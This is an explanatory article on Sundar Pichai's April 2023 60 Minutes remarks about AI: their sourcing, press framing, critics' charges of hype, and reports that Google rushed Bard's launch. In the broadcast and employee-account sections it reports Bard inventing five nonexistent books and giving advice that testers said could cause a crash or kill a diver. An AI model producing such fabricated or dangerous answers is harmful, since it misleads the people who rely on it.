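# Sundar Pichai's 2023 "60 Minutes" remarks on AI: "keep me up at night" and "not for a company to decide"

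## What Pichai said, and where each sentence comes from

In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, talked about AI with Scott Pelley of CBS News's *60 Minutes*. When Pelley asked what kept him up at night, Pichai answered that AI "can be very harmful if deployed wrongly". On the values that AI systems should follow, he said, "It's not for a company to decide." The two statements come from different moments of the interview, and CBS published them in different places.

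### Google in early 2023

Pichai joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive 11 years later, according to NDTV. Since 2019 he has also run its parent company, Alphabet. Search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of Alphabet's revenue, according to Fortune. Chatbots threatened that income because people who get an answer in a paragraph have less need for a page of links. *60 Minutes* also asked Pichai about this, in a CBS News online clip titled "60 Minutes asked Google CEO: 'Have you killed your cash cow?'"

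The threat had arrived quickly. OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft linked its search engine to a chatbot, and in March Google opened a waiting list for its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini in 2024. In *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*, Prakash (2023) writes that a factual mistake by Bard in a public demonstration wiped $100 billion off Google's market value, and that ChatGPT had over 100 million monthly users at the time.

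In the week before the broadcast, the Biden administration asked for public comments on possible AI rules. Google was fighting two antitrust cases, and The Hindu reported that the US Department of Justice had just argued that tools like ChatGPT might have appeared years earlier without Google's search monopoly. In March 2023, the pause letter had called for a six-month halt to the most advanced AI work. Pichai responded to it before the broadcast, on a podcast that Fortune (2023) covered.

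### The broadcast of 16 April

The programme ran for about 27 minutes. *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* is CBS News' own transcript, and *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* is Rev's, with time stamps.

Pelley first asks whether society is prepared. Pichai says no, because institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes, but he is optimistic because he has never seen so many people worry about a technology so early. Two Google executives, Sissie Hsiao and James Manyika, then demonstrate Bard. Manyika explains that Bard runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. He offers Pelley the words "peanut butter and", and Pelley supplies "jelly". Bard writes long answers the same way, without looking anything up, which is why it can be fluent and wrong. When Manyika asked it about inflation,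 it recommended five books that do not exist. Pichai concedes that nobody in the field has solved this problem, which the industry calls hallucination.

The first half goes on to cover jobs, disinformation and emergent properties, which are abilities a model develops without being trained for them. Pelley's example is a Google program that picked up Bengali. The second half moves to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where Demis Hassabis and Raia Hadsell show a chess program, a database of protein structures and robots that taught themselves football. It then returns to California for more robots. Everyone Pelley interviews on air works for Google. The narration includes one sentence, at about the 25-minute mark, on critics' view that the rush to AI comes too fast. Pichai is the last interviewee to speak.

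CBS repeated the programme on 9 July 2023. Pichai later gave *60 Minutes* another interview, unrelated to either remark, which Business Today covered in *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026).

### The up-at-night remark

Neither transcript contains the "keep me up at night" remark. The transcribers probably didn't miss it, since the two texts agree and, according to a note under the CBS version, its editors corrected it against the video.

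The remark comes from a separate clip on the network's website, CBS News' *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*. The page gives Pelley's question, "What keeps you up at night around this issue of AI?", and says that Pichai spoke of several concerns, but it does not print his answer. Bloomberg's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight* has the fullest version of the answer. Pichai first names "the urgency to work and deploy it in a beneficial way", then says, in the part people remember, that AI "can be very harmful if deployed wrongly". He adds that "we don't have all the answers there yet" and that the technology is moving fast, and he finishes: "So does that keep me up at night? Absolutely." Bloomberg Law's copy of the story is time-stamped 3:15 UTC on 17 April 2023, which was 11:15 p.m. on 16 April in New York, so Bloomberg had the quotation within hours of the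 broadcast.

Pichai's full answer is less alarming than the short quotation. Part of what keeps him up at night is pressure to get AI out to people in a useful form, and quoting only the harm leaves that out. The danger he describes is in how AI is deployed, meaning released for people to use, and he says nothing here against developing it.

It is less clear who Pichai thought might deploy AI wrongly. Bloomberg took him to mean companies in a hurry. CBS read him somewhat differently in an extra article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How Google's 'Don't Be Evil' Motto Has Evolved For the AI Age* (2023). It describes a worry that Google's technology might be "deployed in harmful ways", and its next sentence concerns malevolent users. Pichai's wording favours Bloomberg's reading, because he uses "deploy" twice in quick succession and the first use plainly refers to the people who build the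 technology. Still, his wording does not exclude misuse by others.

Reporters also heard the words differently. The phrase is "very harmful to deploy wrongly" in The Hindu, but "if deployed wrongly" in Bloomberg and in City A.M.'s *How AI is proving a virtual nightmare for Google boss*. That difference barely affects the meaning, but another one between The Hindu and Bloomberg does. Pichai says that responsible people at OpenAI are trying to work out how to approach the technology. In Bloomberg's version he adds "and so are we", which vouches for Google too, where The Hindu has only "and so on".

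Several reports imply that CBS televised the clip, but they don't settle the question. Bloomberg wrote of an interview "broadcast Sunday", and AIwire (2023) treated the remark as part of the episode. A viewer, Tony, wrote in a blog post the next day, *CBS "60 Minutes" Interviews Google CEO Sundar Pichai on Artificial Intelligence!*, that Pichai had voiced concern in the previous night's programme about AI being "harmful" if deployed wrongly. Journalists used the word "broadcast" loosely that week. None of Bloomberg's quotations from Pichai appear in the programme's transcript. Prakash credits Sunday's broadcast with a line about AI being more profound than fire or electricity, which is not in the transcript either. Tony may have watched the clip online or read the news before writing.

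Judging by CBS's own listings, however, the up-at-night answer was most likely an online extra and almost certainly not in the programme itself. CBS News' *7/9/2023* (2023), the page for the July repeat, lists the clip separately, beside others on search and on global regulation. CBS did broadcast some additional footage on 14 April, when its breakfast show carried a preview, CBS's *"60 Minutes" tours Google's AI lab* (2023). These records don't show whether the up-at-night answer aired in a similar slot.

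In the clip, Pichai describes a worry about release, while in the broadcast he answers a question about something else. Joining the two remarks therefore creates a statement he did not make.

### The not-for-a-company remark

Pichai's last answer begins at 26:12 in Rev's timing. CBS cut whatever question prompted it, so a viewer has to guess what "these" refers to when he says that "these are deep questions". He goes on to discuss alignment, the field's term for making an AI system act in accordance with human values and intentions, rather than the laws and treaties in Pelley's narration just before. He calls the questions by that name and asks how developers can build systems that are "aligned to human values", including morality.

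He then says that the development of AI "needs to include not just engineers, but social scientists, ethicists, philosophers". This is a claim about who takes part in the work, and a company could meet it by hiring such people, without giving up any power.

After a sentence about the need to be thoughtful, Pichai turns to who should decide. "These are all things society needs to figure out as we move along," he says, and he closes by saying that it is "not for a company to decide." The "it" refers to the matters he has just left to society, namely which values AI should have. He gives ethicists and other experts a role in development but does not say that they should write the rules.

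By "society", Pichai could mean legislatures, regulators, courts, or just public opinion; he names no body and no procedure. "As we move along" implies that society will work out the answers while development continues, and he does not suggest that companies should wait for them. "A company" could mean that no single firm should settle these questions alone, which would leave room for the industry to settle them jointly, or that firms should not settle them at all. Prakash's paraphrase, that the questions were for all of society "rather than specific companies", is closer to the first meaning. The Hill's *Google CEO says AI will impact 'every product of every company'* (2023) reported him as saying that society must decide collectively how to integrate AI, which is a broader subject than the values inside a system.

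Some outlets altered the passage. Tech.co reversed its order and printed it as one continuous quotation, with "It's not for a company to decide" directly before the sentence about social scientists and ethicists. In that order, "This is why" links the two claims, and Pichai seems to propose that the experts decide instead of the company. *AI is dangerous, can threaten national security, society needs to adapt* (Das, 2023) makes the same reversal and rewords the second sentence. In Fox Business' *Google CEO touts AI as more 'profound' than electricity*, regulations must align with human values, but Pichai was speaking of AI systems. The transcript is a more reliable source for quoting the remark.

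### Regulations, treaties and nuclear arms

The broadcast also includes a call for regulation of AI in the economy, laws against abuse and treaties between nations. Pelley narrates this in his own words as a summary of what Pichai "told us", and no footage of Pichai saying it follows. CBS News' companion article, *The AI revolution*, attributes the same list to him with "Pichai said", so a reader of that article alone would take it for Pichai's own statement.

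Pichai himself called for law in the additional material. In the extract on Slashdot, he says that there "has to be regulation" and that people who make harmful deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of someone saying or doing what they never said or did, must face consequences. Prakash's version of the quotation has two more words at the start: "Over time, there has to be regulation." CBS uses the same phrase in describing the clip on global rules, where he thinks that "over time we would need to figure out global frameworks". Pelley, by contrast, speaks in his narration of society adapting "quickly". Pichai may have said something similar in footage that CBS did not use. In the words that can be traced to him, he expects regulation but does not call for it immediately. Even so, his emphasis had shifted since an earlier interview carried by NDTV, in which he said of AI: "I do think companies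 should self-regulate."

City A.M. reported that Pichai wanted government scrutiny of AI similar to the global frameworks for nuclear arms. Neither transcript mentions nuclear weapons. Das similarly reported that Pichai, asked about regulation, said countries might one day need AI treaties comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Neowin's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for global AI regulations* describes a clip in which he called AI a matter of national security and predicted that treaties would develop. This is probably the clip on global frameworks that CBS lists, and it is the most likely origin of the nuclear comparison. But City A.M. and Das both paraphrase, and neither makes clear whether Pichai or Pelley brought up nuclear arms, so these reports are not enough to justify quoting the comparison as Pichai's words.

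### How the press framed the remarks

Bloomberg presented the interview as a warning against haste. City A.M.'s headline referred to Pichai's "sleepless nights", but the article doesn't quote him using that phrase. The Hill led with the call for regulation. Prakash was struck by how little was new. Pichai had already ranked AI above fire and electricity at a Google event in 2018, and had added that fire "kills people, too".

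Fordyce and Murray (2023) gave the most sceptical account in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*. They described Google as a worried, normally press-shy company on a "PR offensive", and Pichai as trying to take the high road by talking openly about what its product got wrong. Even if they were right about the motive, what he said about hallucination and deepfakes would be no less true.

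These accounts differ partly because they draw on different footage. Fordyce and Murray quote only the programme, in which Pichai mostly shows and defends a new product, while Bloomberg quotes only the additional material, in which Pelley asks him outright what worries him.

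## Pichai's position: release in steps and let society set the rules

Pichai made his case for gradual release in parts, some in the broadcast and some in the extra footage, but together they form an argument.

Pichai's argument for releasing AI in steps begins with the mismatch he described to Pelley between how fast the technology develops and how fast institutions adapt. If legislatures need years to adjust, they should start early, which is hard to do when nobody outside a laboratory has seen the technology. In CBS News's transcript, Pichai says it is good that "some of these technologies are getting out", because people can then "process what's happening" and begin to debate it. On this view, a company that kept its models private until they were perfect would end up releasing a very powerful system to a public with no experience of weaker ones.

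When Pelley suggested that Google was releasing Bard slowly so that society could get used to it, Pichai called that "one part of it". He said Google also wanted feedback from users so that it could build "more robust safety layers" before releasing more capable models. Feedback matters more for language models than for ordinary software because developers can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. Pichai used the term "black box" for this. Engineers can't find such faults by reading the code, so they have to watch the model in use, and users try things that testers never thought of. In the meantime, Pichai told Pelley, Google was holding back versions of Bard that could reason, plan and connect to internet search.

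Pichai wanted laws to deal with the remaining harms that no developer can prevent alone, and he gave deepfakes as an example. Prakash reports that Pichai compared detecting them to filtering spam in Gmail, a "cat and mouse game" in which Google keeps improving its filter. He doubted that detection would be enough. A filter may catch a fake video, but the person who made it can try again with another tool, and only a law can punish that person.

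### Urgency and fear

This background helps explain the up-at-night remark. Its two worries, the urgency to deploy AI and the fear of deploying it wrongly, are both about when to release it. If AI can help a doctor catch a cancer, every month of delay harms patients, but a company that releases it carelessly harms other people.

Pichai has personal reasons for seeing delay as harmful. His family in Chennai waited about five years for a telephone. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that before it came, he had to travel two hours each way to the hospital for blood test results, and the staff might tell him to return the next day. With the telephone, getting the results took five minutes. He has told the story of the telephone for years, including in the broadcast.

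The Hindu read the urgency less charitably, as worry about "the need to deploy AI technology quickly", and Google did have commercial reasons to hurry that spring. But the words "in a beneficial way" support the more charitable reading, as does Pichai's warning in the same interview against "race conditions", which The Hindu explained as companies competing to launch their products first. He still intended to release AI products. Ten days before the broadcast, Fortune (2023) quoted his promise that Google would "be bold and ship things" while being "very responsible", and reported his confirmation that people would be able to question language models inside Google Search.

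### The 2020 article and the pause letter

Pichai held most of these views well before Bard existed. In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, a Financial Times article, Pichai (2020) wrote that companies could not simply build new technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used". He had "no question" that AI needed regulation and said the only question was how to approach it. 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (2020) described the article as his first big public move since taking over Alphabet the month before.

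The article is more specific than anything he said on television. He thought existing rules would be enough for some uses, such as AI-assisted heart monitors, which medical regulators already oversee, but that self-driving cars would need new ones. He suggested that Europe's data protection law could serve as a foundation and said governments would have to align their rules internationally, which required "agreement on core values". He also wanted proportionate regulation that weighed harms against benefits. He ended with a warning about delay, writing that AI could improve billions of lives and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so".

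"Not for a company to decide" could rule out a decision by any single company or by companies acting together. In 2020 Pichai wrote of challenges "that no one company or industry can solve alone", so he was not proposing that the large AI developers settle matters among themselves. But "alone" still leaves them a role, and he offered Google's expertise to regulators as "a helpful and engaged partner".

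The pause letter tested this position in March 2023. Its signatories wanted to halt only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Pichai responded on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. Asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause "without getting governments involved".

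This is a reasonable objection to stopping alone. A laboratory that stops while its rivals continue loses ground, and the rivals build the dangerous systems anyway. But the signatories had anticipated this objection, writing that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. Pichai supported regulation in the same interview but did not endorse a moratorium. His objection explains why Google would not pause by itself, but not why he did not ask governments to stop everyone. The closest he came to giving a reason was saying that AI is "too important an area not to regulate well" and that we should "take our time thinking about these things", though Google and its competitors would keep training models in the meantime.

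The letter's signatories wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Pichai said much the same on CBS two weeks later, and he called the spirit of the letter good. Asked whether AI could destroy humanity, he did not dismiss the idea but placed it within a "spectrum of possibilities". They disagreed about what should happen while society decides. The signatories wanted to slow development, so that developers would build a powerful system only once they were confident it would be safe. Pichai's approach was to slow public release instead, and he expected some of that confidence to come from releasing weaker systems and watching what happened.

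In a second Financial Times article in May 2023, Pichai repeated his line about regulating AI well. In it, he called for the United States and the European Union to work together on "robust" rules, according to City AM's *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns AI is ‘too important not to regulate’*.

### What he has said since

By 2025 Pichai was speaking more bluntly about danger. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman asked for his "p(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability that AI destroys human civilisation, and put his own at about 10%. Pichai gave no number but said "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

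He was still optimistic. From running a company, he believed that an organisation can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards the same goal. Humanity seldom shares a goal, but Pichai thought that a high enough risk of catastrophe would give it one, and people would then work together to reduce the risk. He called this a "self-modulating" effect.

The idea depends on people recognising the danger while they can still do something about it. Governments might unite after a visible accident that kills few people, but not over a threat that experts dispute until it is too late. In 2023 Pichai declined to pause because others might carry on, and even if everybody agreed about the danger, that problem would remain unless somebody could check that the others had stopped. He did not tell Fridman how such checks would work.

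In February 2026, Pichai addressed world leaders at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In the speech, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) said that a good outcome was "neither guaranteed nor automatic" and that governments had a vital role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks". He said they should also be "innovators" who bring AI into public services and speed up its adoption. He again paired boldness with responsibility, but responsibility now meant mostly wider access, job training and tools for identifying AI-generated content. He did not discuss holding models back, though the omission may mean little because this was a ceremonial speech in which he also announced details of a $15 billion investment in the host country.

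In May 2026, *Hard Fork* interviewed Pichai for the second time, in *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026). The hosts cited a New York Times poll in which about 16% of people said AI was mostly good and about 35% said it was mostly bad. Pichai said the anxiety was natural and even healthy. "In democracies," he said, "you need citizens to be engaged and aware, and make their preferences known", because this leads to action. He made a similar point that month on *Decoder*, The Verge's podcast, saying that the public needs a voice in how democratic societies deploy AI, according to PPC Land (2026).

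While the White House was preparing an executive order on AI, the *Hard Fork* hosts asked Pichai whether the government should see new models before release. He was waiting for the details but called the approach "prudent". He said that if a model finds a security hole that could affect a government agency, the agency needs time to prepare.

Pichai is now more specific than he was in 2023 about who should act. Where he then spoke of "society," he now refers to citizens who state their preferences and governments that may examine a model in advance. He still believes in gradual release. Discussing Spark, a Google agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, he compared it to persuading people to sit in the back of a self-driving car and said, "We did it in steps."

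In June 2025, Pichai expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of mental work people do, to arrive slightly after 2030. Eleven months later, he would not choose between three to five years and five to ten, but recent progress had moved him towards the earlier end.

### If rivals do not wait

Gradual release gives society time only if other companies also release gradually. Holding back a stronger version of Bard would not give legislators more time if a competitor released something equally strong. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT when Google opened Bard to the public, and BNN Bloomberg contrasted Google's "deliberately measured and circumspect" pace with the race that ChatGPT had started.

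The rest of the argument is stronger. Google can still learn from a small release whatever OpenAI does, and a fault in a product with few users harms fewer people. But a small release is badly suited to detecting harm that appears only when millions of people have the tool, and Pichai told Pelley that fake videos could do great damage "on a societal scale".

His answer on rivals, as on the pause letter, is that governments have to be involved. He has also acknowledged the effects of competition without that involvement. On *Decoder* he attributed some of the low-quality AI material now filling the web to an early phase in which companies gain by moving fast. He described Google's reaction to ChatGPT in similar terms. People had taken up AI faster than Google had modelled, and he reorganised the company to make decisions more quickly, which was probably sensible management but meant speeding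 up rather than waiting.

Pichai used the phrase "race conditions" again in the 2026 *Hard Fork* interview, when the hosts asked about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. He said responsible laboratories approaching that point would consult widely outside their own organizations, and that "we all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI." In 2023, according to The Hindu, he had applied the warning to companies launching products at the time. In 2026 he applied it to a stage that he said the industry had not reached. Restraint may well matter most at that stage, but the companies will have spent years racing by then, and Pichai named no agreement or authority that would make them stop.

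### Who "society" is

For particular uses of AI, Pichai has a fair answer to the complaint that "society" can't decide anything. The 2020 article cites medical regulators and data protection law, and a legislature can make it a crime to publish a harmful deepfake. Citizens who press their representatives for such laws are doing what he recommends.

Pichai's "not for a company to decide" remark, however, concerned the values inside an AI system, and he did not fully address how to set those. A regulator of heart monitors has no say in how a chatbot should discuss abortion or a contested election, and a security check before release would not settle that either. On the broadcast, he recommended involving ethicists and philosophers, and in an interview that MIT Sloan reported, he said universities' perspective was very important because companies could not do this alone. He has not said who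 should choose when these advisers disagree, or when the citizens of two countries want different things from the same product. Developers can't leave the choice open in the meantime, because a model that answers questions about abortion will answer them in some particular way.

Pichai's support for government review is also conditional on it being done in a way that "doesn't overly slow things down", though he said the balance might shift as the technology advances. A review that causes almost no delay could still catch a dangerous security flaw, but it would do little about the mismatch he described to Pelley, since institutions that adapt too slowly need more time.

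## The critics' case: hype, evaded responsibility and hypocrisy

Critics began responding to the programme the day after it aired. AI researchers accused CBS and Google of hype over a claim about the Bengali language. The linguist Emily Bender accused Pichai of dodging responsibility for a product that he admitted nobody fully understood. A conservative website called him a hypocrite on weak evidence, but reporters who talked to Google's employees found much stronger evidence for the same charge. Of these criticisms, only the charge of hypocrisy is directly about whether he meant what he said.

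### Did a Google program teach itself Bengali?

Pelley told viewers that one Google program "adapted, on its own" to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know." Manyika then said that with very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali." Prompting a model means giving it a question or a few worked examples, without training it further. *60 Minutes* also posted on Twitter that the program spoke a foreign language "it was never trained to know," as Fox News reported. CBS did not name the program on air, but a spokesperson told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, the language model behind Bard.

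The claim was false. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face, looked up Google's paper on PaLM. On 17 April Mitchell (2023) wrote on Twitter that the programme's statement "appears to be a lie". According to BuzzFeed News, the paper lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. Mitchell explained that a model trained on some Bengali "will quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali" when prompted in it.

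PaLM's training data was so large that even a 0.026% share contained a lot of Bengali. The Daily Beast gives the paper's count as roughly 194 million Bengali tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. That count is consistent with the percentage. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) puts PaLM's training data at 780 billion tokens, 5% of it computer code, and 0.026% of the rest is about 193 million. Even at five tokens to a word, that much Bengali would fill nearly 400 novels.

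In response, Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM had no training in Bengali. He said PaLM had learned "basic sentence completion" in many languages, but Google had not trained it to translate between them or to answer questions. On this account, PaLM had been trained on Bengali, and the surprise was what it could do with the language. If a model learns only to continue Bengali and English text but can then translate between them, it has done something its developers did not teach it. Pelley obscured this distinction by applying "not trained to know" to the language itself.

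Pichai had described the same ability more carefully in May 2022, eleven months before the broadcast, when he presented PaLM at Google's developer conference. He showed the model two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in Bengali and English, and then asked it new ones. When it named the national song of Bangladesh, Pichai (2022) called this "not that surprising because you would expect that content to exist in Bengali". He already assumed, then, that PaLM had been trained on Bengali text. He was impressed that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

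He was wrong on that point. Briakou and her two co-authors, both of whom worked at Google, searched PaLM's training data for passages that mix English with any of 44 other languages, then looked within those passages for sentences that closely match in meaning. They found 43,046 Bengali–English pairs. Nobody had added these on purpose; web pages and books often include translations. The researchers warn that their automatic tools make mistakes, especially in less common languages, but mistakes are unlikely to account for all 43,046 pairs.

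How much these stray translations helped PaLM is uncertain. The researchers trained two smaller versions of the model with and without them. Without them, the version with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) translated much worse, and the version with 8 billion declined less. PaLM had 540 billion, and the researchers did not retrain it without the translations. Google's claim is therefore true only in a weaker form, because PaLM was not specifically trained to translate but its training data included tens of thousands of examples.

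Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, called Manyika's "all of Bengali" an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim" and asked how Google had tested it. In their study, Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia into Bengali. With a standard prompt and no examples, it replied in Bengali only two-thirds of the time. With five examples it always did, and its score rose from 27.8 to 47.2 on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a human translation. Manyika was right that a little prompting makes a large difference, but these scores fall far short of "all of Bengali".

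The charge of hype can hold even if nobody lied. In *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, a note named after Bender's blog post, Bjarnason (2023) quotes her point that "if you create ignorance about the training data", the system's performance will of course be surprising. Mitchell added that belief in "magic" properties "serves Google's PR goals". She also suspected that Google's executives "literally don't understand how it works", but Pichai's 2022 speech suggests that he did understand this part. That makes his silence harder to excuse, because he could have corrected the programme. Google's correction came from a spokesperson replying to a reporter.

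Still, Pichai said neither of the disputed lines. CBS placed his "black box" answer right after Manyika's, so he seems to be commenting on Bengali, but the programme does not include the question he was answering. The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* later printed Pelley's narration as a quotation from Pichai and identified the AI model as Bard. When the clip spread again in February 2026, NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities" Viral Again* (2026) credited him with describing the Bengali translations, although it also explained that the model had been trained on multiple languages.

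### The human mind and humility

After the "black box" answer, Pelley asked Pichai how Google could have "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand" in her post, which AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* quotes at length. Pelley had asked about a company's decision to release a product, and the state of brain science has no bearing on that. She wrote, "Are humans something that companies 'turn loose' on society?" In her view, the comparison invited viewers to think of Bard as something like a person, whose behaviour everyone has to live with or patiently improve, rather than a product whose maker is responsible for it.

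Pichai's answer contains a defensible idea. People rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were justified because they had evidence of what it did to patients. But this only helps Pichai if Google had comparable evidence about Bard. Even then, Google would be responsible for any harm Bard caused, just as a drug company is responsible for a harmful pill whether or not anyone understands how it affects the body.

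A little later, Pelley asked how a program that predicts words could write so movingly about grief. Pichai said that some people think these systems only repeat what they have seen online, while others see signs of creativity and reasoning, and that "we need to approach this with humility". That was a sensible answer to an open scientific question, but in the next sentence he said it was good that such technology was getting out. Bender objected to releasing a system without knowing what it is. She wrote that humility would mean "not putting out unscoped, untested systems" and considering the needs of the people those systems affect.

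"Untested" is too strong for Bard. Google's employees had tried it before the launch, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company limited how much people could interact with it and kept it on a separate site from the search engine. "Unscoped" is harder to answer. It means roughly that nobody has settled what the system is for. In the broadcast, Hsiao presented Bard as a tool for brainstorming and for drafting speeches, blog posts and emails. Minutes later, CBS showed Bard's answer about inflation, which included the five invented books.

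Bender also told BuzzFeed News that when technology leaders invite people to believe in mysterious emergent properties, "that makes it harder to create appropriate regulation", and that companies must not shift accountability onto the systems themselves. A legislator who believes that PaLM taught itself Bengali has little reason to ask what Google put in the training data, even though a law could require the company to disclose it.

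Pichai drew the opposite conclusion. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that AI is "so different and so deep that we would need societal regulations". He has a point, because legislators have good reason to demand tests when a company can't explain why its product fails. Pichai was right to admit to the black box, but Google could still find out what the training data contained, who tested the model and who approved its release. It had published the breakdown of PaLM's training data by language, which Mitchell used to check the broadcast.

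Bender's objection also applies to Pichai's remark that this is "not for a company to decide". A company that leaves AI's values to society while putting its product on the market can later blame society for the result. Pichai did not blame society in the interview. He told Pelley that "we all have to be responsible in each step along the way", and so accepted some responsibility on Google's behalf. But "we all" spreads that responsibility widely, even though Google itself decided to release Bard.

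### What NewsBusters got wrong

Two days after the broadcast, NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the news media, published *HYPOCRISY* (2023). The headline said that Google's chief executive "Advises Pullback on AI Development" while his company builds AI. The article concluded that he wanted other companies to slow down while Google moved ahead, and that he was "just paying lip service" to caution.

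Pichai had not advised pulling back. His "keep me up at night" remark, which the article quotes, begins with the urgency of deploying AI. NewsBusters also criticised him for not signing the pause letter, but this counts in his favour. Signing it and then training larger models would have been hypocritical, whereas Pichai continued without having promised to pause.

In the most damaging quotation in the NewsBusters article, Pichai says that releasing a very powerful technology "gives society no time to adapt". In Bloomberg's fuller version, the sentence opens with "One of the points they have made is", where "they" refers to OpenAI. NewsBusters cut those words, which makes a rival's argument look like Pichai's own. He did go on to call it "a reasonable perspective", so he can't disown it. But the argument is for releasing AI gradually, not for holding it back. Pichai also made that case himself,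 and Google had just released Bard.

### How Google launched Bard

Stronger evidence appeared on 19 April, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Insurance Journal reprinted it in full as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The investigation was not a response to the interview. It never mentions the interview, and the reporters could hardly have gathered all this material in the three days after the broadcast. The New York Times had covered some of the same events before the broadcast, in an article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

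Google asked employees to try Bard before its launch in March. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, and many agreed.

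In March two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team submitted a risk evaluation. Two people told the Times that the reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Jen Gennai, who ran the team, took the recommendation out and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputes this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

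If Gennai is right, she did not hide the dangers from her superiors, but calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' chance to object. Bloomberg's sources said Google's leaders had settled on the word "experiments" in the hope that the public would forgive the flaws. When Pelley asked on air whether Bard was safe for society, Pichai answered "I think so", on the grounds that Google had launched it only "as an experiment in a limited way".

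The pressure had been building since December 2022, when Google's leaders responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red". That month Gennai told her colleagues that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Two employees said that most products did not need an ethics review. The Times reports that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives that Pichai was pushing hard for release. In a recording the Times reviewed, Gennai summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

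More than a dozen of Bloomberg's sources traced the trouble to the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethical AI team together. In 2020 Google blocked them from publishing a paper, co-written by Bender, which warned that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text. Google pushed Gebru out that December and Mitchell the following February. The Times says that Gebru had criticised the company's diversity efforts and that Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account, while Bloomberg describes a dispute over fairness in AI research. Google then promised to double the ethics team, but by 2023 workers were calling it disempowered and demoralised.

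Mitchell and Bender therefore had a history with Google before they criticised the broadcast. That history is a reason to check their claims, and Google's own paper supports Mitchell's main one.

Google's spokesperson Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI Principles. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Google told the Times that it had limited Bard's release because of the internal debates. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reports that Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later denied at the US antitrust trial that the company had rushed Bard out, but it found her denial hard to believe.

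The eighteen people who spoke to Bloomberg are not a cross-section of Google, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters. But Bloomberg also had screenshots and documents. Gennai's replies confirm that her team evaluated the risks and that Google then went ahead, though what she changed is still in dispute.

### From conduct to sincerity

Google had been cautious for years before ChatGPT, with Pichai as chief executive throughout. According to the Times, it judged a 2020 chatbot called Meena too risky to release. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes how executives repeatedly refused to let two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, show their chatbot to people outside the company.

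This makes it unlikely that he invented the worry for television. More likely, Google's leaders had a real concern but gave it less weight once a rival threatened the search business. They may have worried more about Google's reputation than about the public, but outsiders can't easily tell, because a harmful chatbot would hurt both.

Pichai also promised very little when he said that AI kept him up at night. He did not say that Google would wait, and people often worry about risks they have decided to take. The employees' accounts do more to undermine his assurance that Bard was safe as launched. A month earlier, two Google reviewers had concluded that it was not ready, and viewers heard nothing about that. Neither report establishes that Pichai had read the evaluation. If he had, he left out something the audience needed to know when he answered "I think so."

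Bloomberg adds that when Google's managers discuss ethics in public, they prefer to talk about uncontrollable future AI, which some people in the field regard as marketing. That complaint doesn't fit this interview well, since Pichai spoke about false answers and fake videos.

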